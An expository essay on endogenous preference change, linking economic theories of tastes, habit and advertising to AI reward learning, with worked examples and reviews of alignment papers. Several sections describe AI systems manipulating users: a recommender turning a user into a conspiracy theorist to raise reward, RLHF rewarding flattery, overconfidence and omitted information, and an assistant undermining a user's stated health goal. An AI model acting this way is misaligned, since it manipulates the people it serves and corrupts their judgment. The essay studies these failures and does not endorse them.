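# Endogenous Preference Change in Value Learning and Long-Range Forecasting

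## What it means for preferences to be endogenous

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, such as tea over coffee or a shorter working week over a larger salary. Preferences are endogenous when they change because of the choices, policies or systems that someone is trying to evaluate or forecast. Economists have mostly assumed the opposite, taking preferences as given and asking how well markets and governments satisfy them. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) illustrates this assumption with Thomas Hobbes's image of men springing from the earth like mushrooms, fully mature and without ties to one another. Bowles argued that markets also influence the values, tastes and personalities of the people who live by them. The same issue has since come up in artificial intelligence, where systems trained to serve people's preferences also affect those preferences.

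A utility function puts a ranking into numbers. Write u(x; θ) for the utility of outcome x to a person whose preferences are θ: she prefers x to y exactly when u(x; θ) is larger than u(y; θ). Machine-learning researchers usually call the same object a reward function. The symbol θ stands for whatever fixes the ranking, and it may be one number or a great many. Preferences that can change need a second formula:

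θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), x(t), a(t))

A person's preferences in the next period depend on her current preferences, on what happens to her now, and on a(t), the action of the system or policy in question. For example, a(t) could be an advertisement, a recommendation, a tax or a new road.

The usual assumption of fixed preferences is the special case in which f returns θ(t) unchanged. A weaker assumption lets θ change over time, but not in response to a or its effects on x. Either assumption simplifies the analysis, because the policy then cannot change the preferences used to judge it.

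*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the same idea as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, the action helps determine the next state, and a single reward function scores each step. In a DR-MDP, the action also helps determine the next θ, so the same step can earn different scores under different values of θ.

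### Four reasons to behave differently

Suppose a commuter, Maya, has driven to work for years and one spring begins to cycle. Let her utility from a trip be minus its cost in dollars, minus a tenth of its length in minutes, plus θ if she cycles. Driving costs $5 and takes 30 minutes, so its utility is −8. Cycling costs $1, she believes it takes 50 minutes, and θ is −4, meaning she would pay $4 to avoid cycling on an otherwise identical trip. She therefore expects a utility of −10 from cycling, so at first she drives. Any of four changes could lead her to cycle instead.

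| What happens | Utility of driving | Utility of cycling | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking goes up by $3 | −11 | −10 | Her options |
| She learns that the ride takes 25 minutes | −8 | −7.5 | Her beliefs |
| She takes the bike absent-mindedly | −8 | −10 | Nothing |
| She comes to like cycling, and θ rises to −1 | −8 | −7 | Her preferences |

When the price of parking goes up, Maya's options get worse, but what she wants stays the same. A pay rise could also change only her options, by letting her afford a fast electric bike. Learning the true length of the ride could change her preference by changing her beliefs, which Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), call a derived preference change. In their example, a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will want the left one on hearing that it has won, though she wanted a winning ticket all along.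 They call a change "fundamental" if no new information explains it, and Maya's growing fondness for cycling would be one of these. They report that economists use "endogenous" and "exogenous" for this contrast. Bowles instead uses "endogenous" to mean that the thing under study helped to cause the change, and this is the sense that matters for judging policies and AI systems.

Someone who picks up the wrong keys on an absent-minded morning has not changed their preferences. People also misclick and tire of questionnaires, and standard models of noisy choice allow for such errors by making the preferred option more likely to be chosen, but not certain.

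An observer who watched Maya for a week could not say which of the four had happened. Longer observation helps, because absent-minded mornings average out and, if the parking charge prompted the switch, she goes back to driving when it is removed. A real change in θ should still affect her choices where its cause is absent. Bowles makes this the key distinction. If preferences are endogenous, and not just behaviours, they explain what people do in situations other than the one that produced them. Maya would then hire a bike on holiday in a town with free parking, where knowing the route to work gives her no reason to cycle.

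All this assumes that a preference is something in Maya's head that helps cause her choices. Many economists have held instead that statements about preferences only describe choices. On the version Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, a person strictly prefers driving to cycling if and only if she never cycles when both are available. So if Maya absent-mindedly cycles one morning when she could have driven, she had no strict preference for the car. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view, mainly because a preference that merely redescribes behaviour cannot explain it. Their objection is especially strong when preferences change, because a slip, a discovery and a new taste differ in what caused the choice.

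The four cases are seldom this easy to separate in real data. Carroll and colleagues let their θ cover a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, because current methods of learning rewards from people do not distinguish between these. For example, a method may interpret a click on clickbait as a preference for it. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief, or a loss of appetite after breakfast, should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they think excluding all such factors would be very challenging. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) represents beliefs and preferences as separate variables, and the θ in u(x; θ) likewise covers only preferences.

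Some answers fit none of the four cases well. People view a medical treatment more favorably when a doctor gives its survival rate than when the doctor gives the equivalent mortality rate. The effect is too systematic to be a slip, and nobody has learned anything new. Kanwal and Tran cite it as evidence that people partly construct their preferences as they answer. If so, asking Maya what she thinks of cycling is itself a small instance of case a.

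### Drift and influence

Some preference change is exogenous drift, which would have happened whatever the system or policy did. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that what people want shifts with age and between generations, and Maya might have taken to cycling at forty in any city. Endogenous change is the difference between the path θ actually follows and the path it would have followed without a.

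Carroll and colleagues make this precise for an AI system by defining a "natural reward evolution", the probability distribution over sequences of θ when the AI always takes a null action. An AI policy influences a person's preferences if it produces any other distribution. By that definition, keeping someone's preferences the same can count as influence. If Maya would otherwise have come to like cycling more, but a route planner keeps θ at −4 by showing her only car routes, the planner has influenced her even though her preferences didn't change.

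Whether a preference change is endogenous depends on whose action a represents. If a new bike lane leads Maya to prefer cycling, the change is endogenous when a is the city planners' action and exogenous when a is an action by the firm that makes her route planner.

An AI system can change a person's preferences indirectly, through other people, so listing the causes of change and picking out the AI's does not isolate its full share. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which every person has an AI assistant. Each person's values move by the sum of four terms: random exploration, a pull towards the average of their neighbours' values, a pull towards the assistant's stored picture of their values, and learning from the social environment. Only the third term explicitly includes the assistant, but the neighbours have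 assistants too, so the pull towards the neighbours' average passes on some of those assistants' influence. Finding the endogenous part requires running the model again with every assistant's pull set to zero and comparing the two paths. This is easy in a simulation, but Carroll and colleagues concede that outside one it is hard even to say what the null action would be.

### Where θ enters as a constant

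Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers assume a person acts to maximise, at least approximately, a sum of rewards over time, and then look for a reward function that explains what she did. A single reward function has to explain all of her recorded behaviour, and the system keeps using it afterwards.

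In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Tomašev and colleagues call arguably the most common approach to aligning AI systems, people instead judge a model's outputs by comparing them. Engineers fit a reward function to these comparisons, then train the model further to produce outputs that score well on it. The fitted function reflects θ at the time of the comparisons, and optimising it assumes that θ will still hold later. Kanwal and Tran observe that both methods, despite their technical differences, assume a single objective whose authority does not change over time.

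Welfare economists study which policies make people better off. The standard view, which *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022) sets out along with its critics, is that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. On this view, an economist comparing a tax with no tax needs a single θ to evaluate both, and assumes that the tax doesn't change it.

Long-range forecasters project incomes, prices and technology decades ahead and work out what people will do with them, as Keynes did in 1930 when he predicted a fifteen-hour working week. Most of them hold θ fixed, assuming that people in the future will have more money and better technology but the same preferences as people today. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues, in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* (2022), describe a case close to Maya's, in which the layout of a city changes how its people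 like to travel. An appraisal that ignores this effect can underestimate the value of low-carbon infrastructure.

### One assumption, two failures

Bowles wrote that if policies affect preferences, economists can "neither accurately predict nor coherently evaluate" the consequences of new policies without taking this into account. Prediction and evaluation fail for different reasons, and Maya's commute shows both. Suppose the city keeps the $3 parking charge for six months. Maya cycles, and each month of cycling raises θ by half a point, from −4 to −1. Then the city drops the charge. A forecaster who still assumes θ is −4 expects her to go back to driving, because driving is worth −8 again and cycling −10. But the charge has raised θ by getting her to cycle, so cycling is now worth −7 and she keeps doing it.

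A better model of habit would fix the forecast but would not settle whether the charge benefited Maya. At the restored prices, a day on the bike is 2 points worse than a day in the car by her old preferences and 1 point better by her new ones. Even with all the facts about her commute, the answer depends on which θ we use. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) reports that prominent economists consider this problem particularly pressing for large-scale interventions, such as those in environmental policy. That seems right, since a programme that rebuilds cities has more ways to change θ than a parking charge does.

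A value learner faces both problems at once, because it acts on the person whose preferences it is estimating and so changes those preferences. If Maya's route planner learns from how satisfied she is with each trip, it can raise its score by finding trips she likes or by getting her to like the trips that are easy to find, and the score doesn't show which it did. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may do best by easing her worries about her health and supporting the unhealthy eating. Alice would then be truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

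*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a less visible version, in which an AI delegate acts on a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. Every step may be consistent with what she asked for. Updating the estimate of θ more often would not help her much, because each new estimate would reflect preferences that the delegate had already helped to form.

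There are four competing views on what an AI system should do about preferences it can alter. The first is that tastes are stable and apparent changes in θ are really changes in prices, skills or knowledge, which would remove most of the problem. The second is that preferences do change and all of a person's successive preferences count, so Maya's old dislike of the saddle still carries some weight alongside her new fondness for it. The third is that AI systems should let preferences develop as they would have anyway. The fourth, which Kanwal and Tran defend, is that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so the task is to decide which kinds are legitimate.

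## How reward learning assumes fixed preferences

All four views assume that someone can find out what a person wants. The usual methods infer this using a model of how people choose that treats the person's preferences, θ, as constant.

### One θ for all the data

Researchers who use IRL usually allow for slips like Maya's absent-minded mornings with the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in physics. The probability that a person picks option x is

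P(x) = exp(β·u(x; θ)) / Σ exp(β·u(y; θ))

where the sum runs over every available option y, including x. The number β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. At the original prices driving is worth −8 to Maya and cycling −10, so with β = 1 she drives with a probability of 88%. For tasks that take many steps, researchers apply the same formula to whole sequences of actions, with total reward in place of u.

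To estimate θ, researchers multiply together the probabilities of the choices they observed and find the θ that makes the product largest. This method assumes fixed preferences because it uses the same θ to calculate the probability of a choice made in March and one made in September.

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A person sees two outputs, A and B, and prefers A with probability

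P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A; θ) − u(B; θ)]))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1. The difference in square brackets is measured in logits. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, +1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. Engineers adjust a neural network's weights to make the recorded comparisons as probable as they can, and one set of weights must fit the whole dataset.

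Suppose a user compares brief answers with detailed ones 200 times. In the first 100 comparisons she favours brief answers by 1 logit and picks them 73 times. Then her taste changes, and in the second 100 she favours detailed answers by 1 logit and picks brief ones 27 times. Brief answers have won 100 of the 200 comparisons, so a model that assumes her preference is fixed fits best with a reward difference of 0. It predicts that she picks brief answers 50% of the time, which is wrong by 23 percentage points in each half. That estimate describes someone who doesn't care how long an answer is, though she did care in both periods, and collecting more data in the same proportions would only make the engineers more confident in it.

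An uneven split can be worse. If three quarters of the comparisons had come before the change, the fitted model would put the probability of choosing a brief answer at 62%. A system that relied on this estimate would give brief answers to someone who now picks detailed ones nearly three times in four.

The pooled record also looks just like that of someone who answered at random, so the fit treats a change of preference as noise. Engineers could try to avoid this by letting θ vary with the date. But each period would then have fewer comparisons, and engineers would still have to decide whether a run of unusual answers came from a new preference or from carelessness.

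### Change or noise

That decision is hard even with good data. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new random order to keep participants from recognising them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

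On average, these 404 people changed their answers to the repeated cases 6–20% of the time. They did so least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the considerations were evenly balanced. A person with a constant θ would show the same pattern under the Boltzmann model, because their answers would change more often in close cases than in easy ones. The count also includes people who gave two different answers within one session. So the 6–20% figure alone is not evidence that anyone's moral views had changed.

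Other results in the study are better signs that preferences moved. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a participant's sessions and measured how often those models agreed about 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the sessions grew further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also split the participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their fitted models. 147 people were in the steadier half on both measures, and 153 were in the less steady half on both.

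The second group was harder to predict. Bradley–Terry models trained on each participant's own answers erred 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steady group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, though that model did worse for every group. Random answers would also produce gaps like these. But the individual models' error for the unsteady group also tended to grow with the number of questions since training, and did so clearly for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Constant noise would have kept the error flat, so either these participants' preferences were shifting or they were answering more carelessly as the study went on.

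Choices alone can't show whether a person's preferences have changed or she is just choosing less carefully. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends on β multiplied by the difference in utility. If someone who used to pick A 73% of the time now picks it 55% of the time, she may care less about the difference between A and B, or she may be paying less attention. Random error alone can't explain a fall to 27%, because it pulls choices towards 50% and never past it. Even then, the cause could be a shortcut she takes when tired, which few people would call a change in her moral views.

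In the kidney study, many participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went by. If they were tired, an AI system should follow their earlier answers, which took everything into account. If they had been working out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues note that methods exist for both situations. Some give recent choices more weight, and others treat inconsistent answers as errors to smooth over. Choosing between them requires knowing why the answers changed, which the record of choices doesn't show. Carroll and colleagues cite a more general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, that behaviour alone is not enough to work out both what a person wants and how she errs.

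Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should also collect people's reasons. Doing so would probably help, but a person who partly constructs her preferences as she answers may construct her reasons the same way.

### A model in which θ can move

Even if an AI system had a person's exact θ at every moment, it would still need to know which θ to serve. The DR-MDP isolates this question.

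The formal model has five parts: a set of states, a set Θ of possible preferences θ, a set of actions, a transition rule and a family of reward functions. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the next preferences are θ′ when the system takes action a in state s and the person has preferences θ. The reward R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that a person with preferences θ gives to the step from s to s′ under action a.

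A policy specifies what the system does in each situation. It is optimal with respect to a given θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored using that θ, regardless of the person's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to have.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his old self. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

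| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The best policy under his original preferences is never to show him such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the best policy under his later preferences is always to show it. No policy is best under both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

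Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues attach the same numbers to a second story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, Diana gives the nudge −100. Once she has exercised, she gives it +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her next time too, whatever she says then. Many people would side with the later Diana, or at least hesitate. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on rewards and transitions must treat Bob and Diana alike, and any reason to treat them differently has to come from outside the model.

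Bob's θ could become part of the state, and one larger reward function could then score every combination of state and θ. This requires no new machinery, since Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express an objective once someone has chosen it. But the larger reward function must include a score for showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them, and setting that score requires deciding whose opinion counts.

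### Three ways to keep score

In current methods, this decision is implicit in when people give their feedback. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some of which are meant to prevent influence altogether. Three resemble common ways of training AI systems. In the table, H is the number of steps.

| Objective | Preferences that score step t | Closest current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | θ(t), those the person has at that step | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning |
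| Final reward | θ(H), those she has at the end | RLHF |
| Initial reward | θ(0), those she had at the start | Training against a frozen reward model |

A recommender that learns by reinforcement typically counts a click or a minute of viewing as reward. The user provides this reward according to her preferences at the time, so the recommender is maximising real-time reward. In Bob's case, this objective favours influencing him if the system plans at least three steps ahead. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob evaluates it, and each later one scores 100. The running totals are −100, 0 and 100, compared with 10, 20 and 30 for leaving him alone. Over H steps, influence scores 100H − 200 and leaving him alone scores 10H, so the lead from influence keeps growing as H increases.

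A defender of real-time reward could accept this result and argue that if Bob really gets ten times as much out of his days as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he is better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes Bob's two selves score on the same scale, which is hard to establish. Letting the original Bob protect himself by reporting a larger penalty, such as −1,000, would not help either, because the later Bob could then report a larger reward, and the two could keep raising their numbers without end.

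They also give an example that I find harder for the defender to accept. Suppose a person now gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After influence, she gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced again. Both selves prefer that the system do nothing. Maximising real-time reward still means influencing her at every step except the last, because the influenced self scores everything higher.

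In RLHF, people judge an output after reading it, so their judgment already reflects any effect the output had on them. That brings RLHF close to final reward, which is even more permissive. Under final reward, influencing Bob earns more reward from the first step. One conspiracy theory makes him a believer, and he then rates it +100, whereas leaving him alone would have earned 10. The original Bob's −100 is never counted. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why language models flatter people, sound more authoritative than they should or leave out inconvenient information. Each of these can win over the person comparing outputs. That person is often a paid rater rather than the user. In that case, the direct incentive is to influence raters, and users are affected only to the extent that the same tactics work on them.

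Initial reward seems to solve both problems, but only when the person's preferences are good at the outset. Engineers learn a reward function once, freeze it and train the system on it, so the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please later. The system leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifted back to his old self by chance, the system would convert him again over his objections.

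Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term others use for whole societies. In their more everyday example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot's reward model is trained, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

An assistant that optimizes a fixed reward function can also still change the person's preferences. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant's best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, because every step is scored by the preferences he had at the start. His preferences then move away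 from those, and he rates his life −10 at each step from then on. Carroll and colleagues point out that this number could be arbitrarily low without changing the best policy. Under real-time reward, the assistant correctly leaves him alone, though the same objective led to Bob's conversion.

The same contrast appears in a cooking game, where a person and a robot make soup together. The person scores points for finished dishes and also enjoys some jobs more than others. Each onion she delivers moves her taste halfway towards liking onions best, and each plate she delivers moves it halfway back. Suppose she starts out enjoying only plates. A dish takes three onions and one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked delivering onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has reason to block the plates until she takes up onions. A robot that maximises her initial reward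 has reason to keep her away from onions, even when delivering one would raise the score, in case she comes to like delivering them.

These matches between objectives and real systems are approximate. They depend on the training data revealing each person's θ at the time of the feedback, on people with the same θ changing in the same ways, and on training covering the people who will later use the system. When these assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes judgments from different people at different times, as in the 50% fit above. Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect this mixture to strike the right balance between a person's earlier and later preferences, and there is no obvious right balance.

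### Methods that track drift

If a frozen θ causes lock-in, the natural remedy is to keep updating it. Two 2026 systems show that this can work well when external factors change preferences.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called PAHF that keeps short written notes about each user. If the notes don't settle a request, the agent asks a question before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it revises the notes. These corrections matter most when preferences drift. An agent that has noted that a user's favourite drink is Coke has no reason to ask, so it will go on bringing Coke after she has switched to Sprite. Liang and colleagues prove that, without corrections, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas with them it grows only with the number of preference changes.

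The first tests of this used language models to play 40 people who asked for household tasks. Halfway through, each simulated person was given a new set of preferences. In the final test, the full agent got 68.8% of tasks right. An agent that could ask questions beforehand but received no corrections got 35.7%, which was worse than the 44.8% for an agent with no memory. In a second set of tests, on online shopping, outdated notes did less damage, and the agent that only asked questions beat the one with no memory by 56.0% to 27.0%.

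*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses changes that affect only some of a user's preferences. Someone who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones, so a system that discards all its old data has to relearn preferences that haven't changed. PEARL predicts how a user will rate each of several responses and tracks how uncertain those predictions are. When a prediction error is larger than usual for that user, it increases its uncertainty about only the features involved. It then tries more alternatives for that user until the predictions improve.

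The test used ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models. After the initial training, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted some users' ratings, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. When they did this to three quarters of the users, a model that never updated earned an average rating of 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing at random earned 0.537, and PEARL earned 0.667. Tracking drift barely lowered the average rating when preferences did not change. In that case, PEARL earned 0.681, and a simpler updating method that did no exploring earned 0.684.

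In both experiments, however, all the drift was exogenous, because the researchers imposed it by swapping the simulated users' preferences or inverting the ratings.

The difference matters because both methods learn from their errors. Suppose a user likes answers of 100 words and her assistant starts by giving her 200. After each answer, her taste moves a tenth of the way towards the length she received, and the assistant's estimate moves three tenths of the way towards her current taste. Within ten answers, her taste and the estimate are less than a word apart, at about 125 words. By the usual measure, the assistant has learned her preference almost perfectly, but that preference has shifted by about 25 words, a quarter of the assistant's original error. If the assistant updated three times as fast, both would settle at 110 words. Faster updating reduces this accidental influence but doesn't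 remove it. The error falls to zero in either case, so it doesn't measure how far her taste has moved.

For a similar reason, retraining doesn't undo lock-in. If the engineers ask Bob again after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely say he wants more of the same, and the new reward function will match the old one.

Regular updating can even add an incentive to influence people. Suppose a recommender picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and engineers repeatedly retrain it on the results. It plans only one recommendation ahead. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, retraining still leads it to the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session. It then has an incentive to change the user's tastes in any way that lengthens the session. They caution that real recommenders are messier than this,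 and that nobody has yet studied how much that weakens the effect.

Tracking preferences perfectly would not solve the problem either. In the conspiracy example, the system already has exact information about Bob's preferences at every step and how each action changes them, but the policy that maximises his real-time reward still turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

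## The view that tastes are stable and circumstances change

Bob's AI system faces a dilemma only because his two selves rank the same outcomes differently. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists can explain behavior without assuming such differences. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men". If they are right, θ is constant, and apparent changes in preference come from changes in prices, income, skills or knowledge. Nobody then has to choose between an earlier θ and a later one.

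### Consumption capital

On this view, people do not want concert tickets or running shoes as such. They want more basic things, such as health, social distinction or the enjoyment of music, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. Households make these for themselves:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(x, t, S)

Each Z is a commodity, x is what the household buys, t is the time it spends, and S is its stock of skill and experience. The part of S that comes from past consumption is called "consumption capital". The function U never changes, but the amount of Z the household gets from the same x and t can change. Z is not sold in shops, so its price is a "shadow price", the household's cost of producing one more unit.

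The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall thought that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill. Suppose a novice needs two hours to get the enjoyment that an experienced listener gets in one, and an hour of her time is worth $20. As she gains experience, the shadow price of that enjoyment falls from $40 to $20, and she consumes more of it, as she might of anything that halved in price. The model also implies that young people have an extra reason to listen, because they have longer to use the skill.

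Heroin works the other way. The commodity is euphoria, and past euphoria uses up the capital that produces it. This raises the shadow price of euphoria, so the user consumes less of it, but he may need more heroin to get that smaller amount. If a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 later, a user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 goes from 1 dose to 1.6, so his heroin use grows even though his tastes haven't changed.

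*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) turned this into a full theory. Utility at each moment is u(y, c, S), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock of past consumption that grows with c and decays at a steady rate. A rational person considers how today's cigarette will affect tomorrow's S. When past use raises present appetite strongly enough, S has a tipping point below which consumption dwindles to nothing and above which it climbs to a high level. A stressful year can push someone past the tipping point and leave them addicted after the stress has ended. The same mechanism implies that people end strong addictions abruptly, and that a smoker who expects cigarettes to cost more next year will smoke less now, whereas one who ignores the future will cut back only when the price rises.

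### Habit and advertising

Habits, in Stigler and Becker's account, save the cost of deciding. A shopper who looks around for the lowest price and then stays with that seller will gradually pay more than she needs to. The best number of purchases to make between searches is approximately

r = √(2C / (δp))

where C is the cost of a search, p is the price she found and δ is the rate at which that price creeps up with each purchase. If a search costs $4 of her time, the item costs $8 and δ is 1%, she should search once every ten purchases. In between, she will look set in her ways. Older people change their habits less when the world changes, but Stigler and Becker don't put this down to different preferences. The old have fewer years in which to recover the cost of learning something new.

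Advertising is a harder case because many people think its purpose is to change tastes. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that its central function is to create desires. Stigler and Becker instead write Z = g(A)·x, where Z is the amount of a commodity such as prestige, x is the quantity of the product, A is the amount of advertising, and g(A) is how much of the commodity the consumer believes each unit of the product gives her. If a $60 pair of shoes seems to provide 2 units of prestige, prestige costs $30 a unit. If a campaign convinces her that the shoes provide 3 units, prestige costs $20 a unit, and she buys more shoes even though her taste for prestige hasn't changed.

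Stigler and Becker say that she may hold this belief "correctly or incorrectly". A false advertisement therefore lowers the shadow price just as a true one does, and the model can predict her purchases without showing that they benefited her.

In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) explain advertising's effect without relying on consumers' beliefs. They treat an advertisement as something people consume that complements the product, as popcorn complements a film. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) writes the utility function as U(A, X, Y), where A is advertising, X is the advertised product and Y is everything else. More advertising always makes another unit of X more valuable, but it can make the viewer better or worse off.

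Suppose a pair of shoes costs a teenager the equivalent of 3 points. Before he sees the advertisement, his life is worth 10 points without the shoes and 12 with them, so he doesn't buy them. The advertisement makes him feel shabby. Now his life is worth 4 points without them and 8 with them, so he buys them and ends up with 5. One unchanging function gives all four scores, and by that function he is 5 points worse off than before he saw the advertisement.

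One can accept the theory of stable tastes and still criticise advertising. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an article on a later book of Becker's, Becker says that consumer behaviour is in some ways easier to explain if many advertisements lower utility. Television companies, for example, have to compensate viewers with programmes. Quiggin (2006), in *becker and murphy on advertising*, concludes that Becker and Murphy's model supports Galbraith in most respects. Under the model, an advertisement is a good only if people would pay to see it, and most advertisements fail that test. Billboards do worst because they take people's attention and give nothing in return, and Quiggin would tax them.

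### Two theories that fit everything

The main argument for stable tastes is methodological. If an economist explains a fall in butter sales by saying that people have gone off butter, no sales figure can prove him wrong, and he could have explained a rise just as easily. Stigler and Becker complain of the "endless degrees of freedom" that changing tastes provide. Explanations based on prices and incomes are constrained by rules, above all that people buy less of something when its price rises. Stigler and Becker recommend assuming that tastes are stable, without claiming to prove it, because the assumption makes researchers keep looking for a cause.

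That is good advice for anyone studying Maya's commute, who should check the price of parking before concluding that she now likes cycling more. But consumption capital is as unobservable as tastes are. The survey *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that changes in the household's production function "may be just as arbitrary" as changes in taste. Saying that listening makes music more relaxing is not very different from saying that it increases the taste for music. Jacobs judges the theory in its pure form "practically irrefutable", because the modeller can choose the commodities, the capital and the formula that connects them.

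Its history partly bears this out. In 1977, Stigler and Becker expected taxes to have little effect on how much addicts use harmful drugs, because they attributed such addictions to demand that hardly responds to price. In 1988, Becker and Murphy concluded that, in the long run, price tends to affect consumption of addictive goods more than that of other goods. Part of the difference is the time allowed for S to adjust, but two models with the same stable tastes still led to very different conclusions about a tax.

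The 1988 model does at least specify how S grows and decays, so researchers can test it. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% after 11 years. They take this as proof that most smokers considered the future. The evidence in Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) is more mixed, with younger and less educated people behaving much more myopically than others.

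These results concern foresight, but people can foresee changes in their own tastes. In economists' models of habit formation, past consumption directly changes how much a person enjoys the same thing today. Jacobs cites a 1981 proof by Spinnewyn that such a model, if the person plans ahead, is equivalent to Stigler and Becker's. Redefining prices and initial wealth converts the habit model into one without habits. A smoker who cuts down before a tax rise is consistent with both models.

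Attempts at self-control are better evidence against a single stable plan. In Becker and Murphy's model of addiction, present and future choices belong to one consistent plan. They insist that this is more than a difference in language from theories that describe addiction as a struggle between two personalities. But someone with such a plan has no reason to restrict her later choices, since she expects to go on choosing what she would choose now. Alice expected to choose differently, so she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Critics of rational addiction make the same point about addicts who willingly enter clinics. Becker answered that an addict may have taken a reasonable gamble and lost, which explains why she regrets starting but not why she wants someone to stop her from continuing.

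### One fixed function over histories

Even Alice can't refute stable tastes in their most general form. Start with any rule for changing preferences, θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), x(t), a(t)), and apply it repeatedly from θ(0). The result is θ(t) = F(θ(0), h(t)), where h(t) is the history of everything that has happened to the person so far. Now define

v(x, h) = u(x; F(θ(0), h))

The function v never changes. At the original prices, it gives cycling −10 when Maya's history contains no cycling and −7 when it contains six months of it. At every date it scores her options exactly as u did, so it also gives the same choice probabilities in the Boltzmann model. If chance affects θ, h has to include the chance events. Anyone who prefers to speak of changing tastes can reverse the translation by relabeling Stigler and Becker's S as θ.

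Alice's case needs one more step, because she ranks next week's meals differently today than she will next week. Suppose a second function scores her whole life at once and subtracts a point each time she departs from what she would in fact do. Her actual conduct, including asking for a ban on Monday and begging for a burger on Friday, then scores 0, the maximum. This function is useless for prediction because one has to know her behaviour before writing it down. But a function of this kind can be written for any record of choices, so no record can show that a person lacks a fixed utility function over histories. Choices can only be evidence against particular versions of the stable-tastes view, such as one that specifies how quickly consumption capital decays.

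### What a value learner gains

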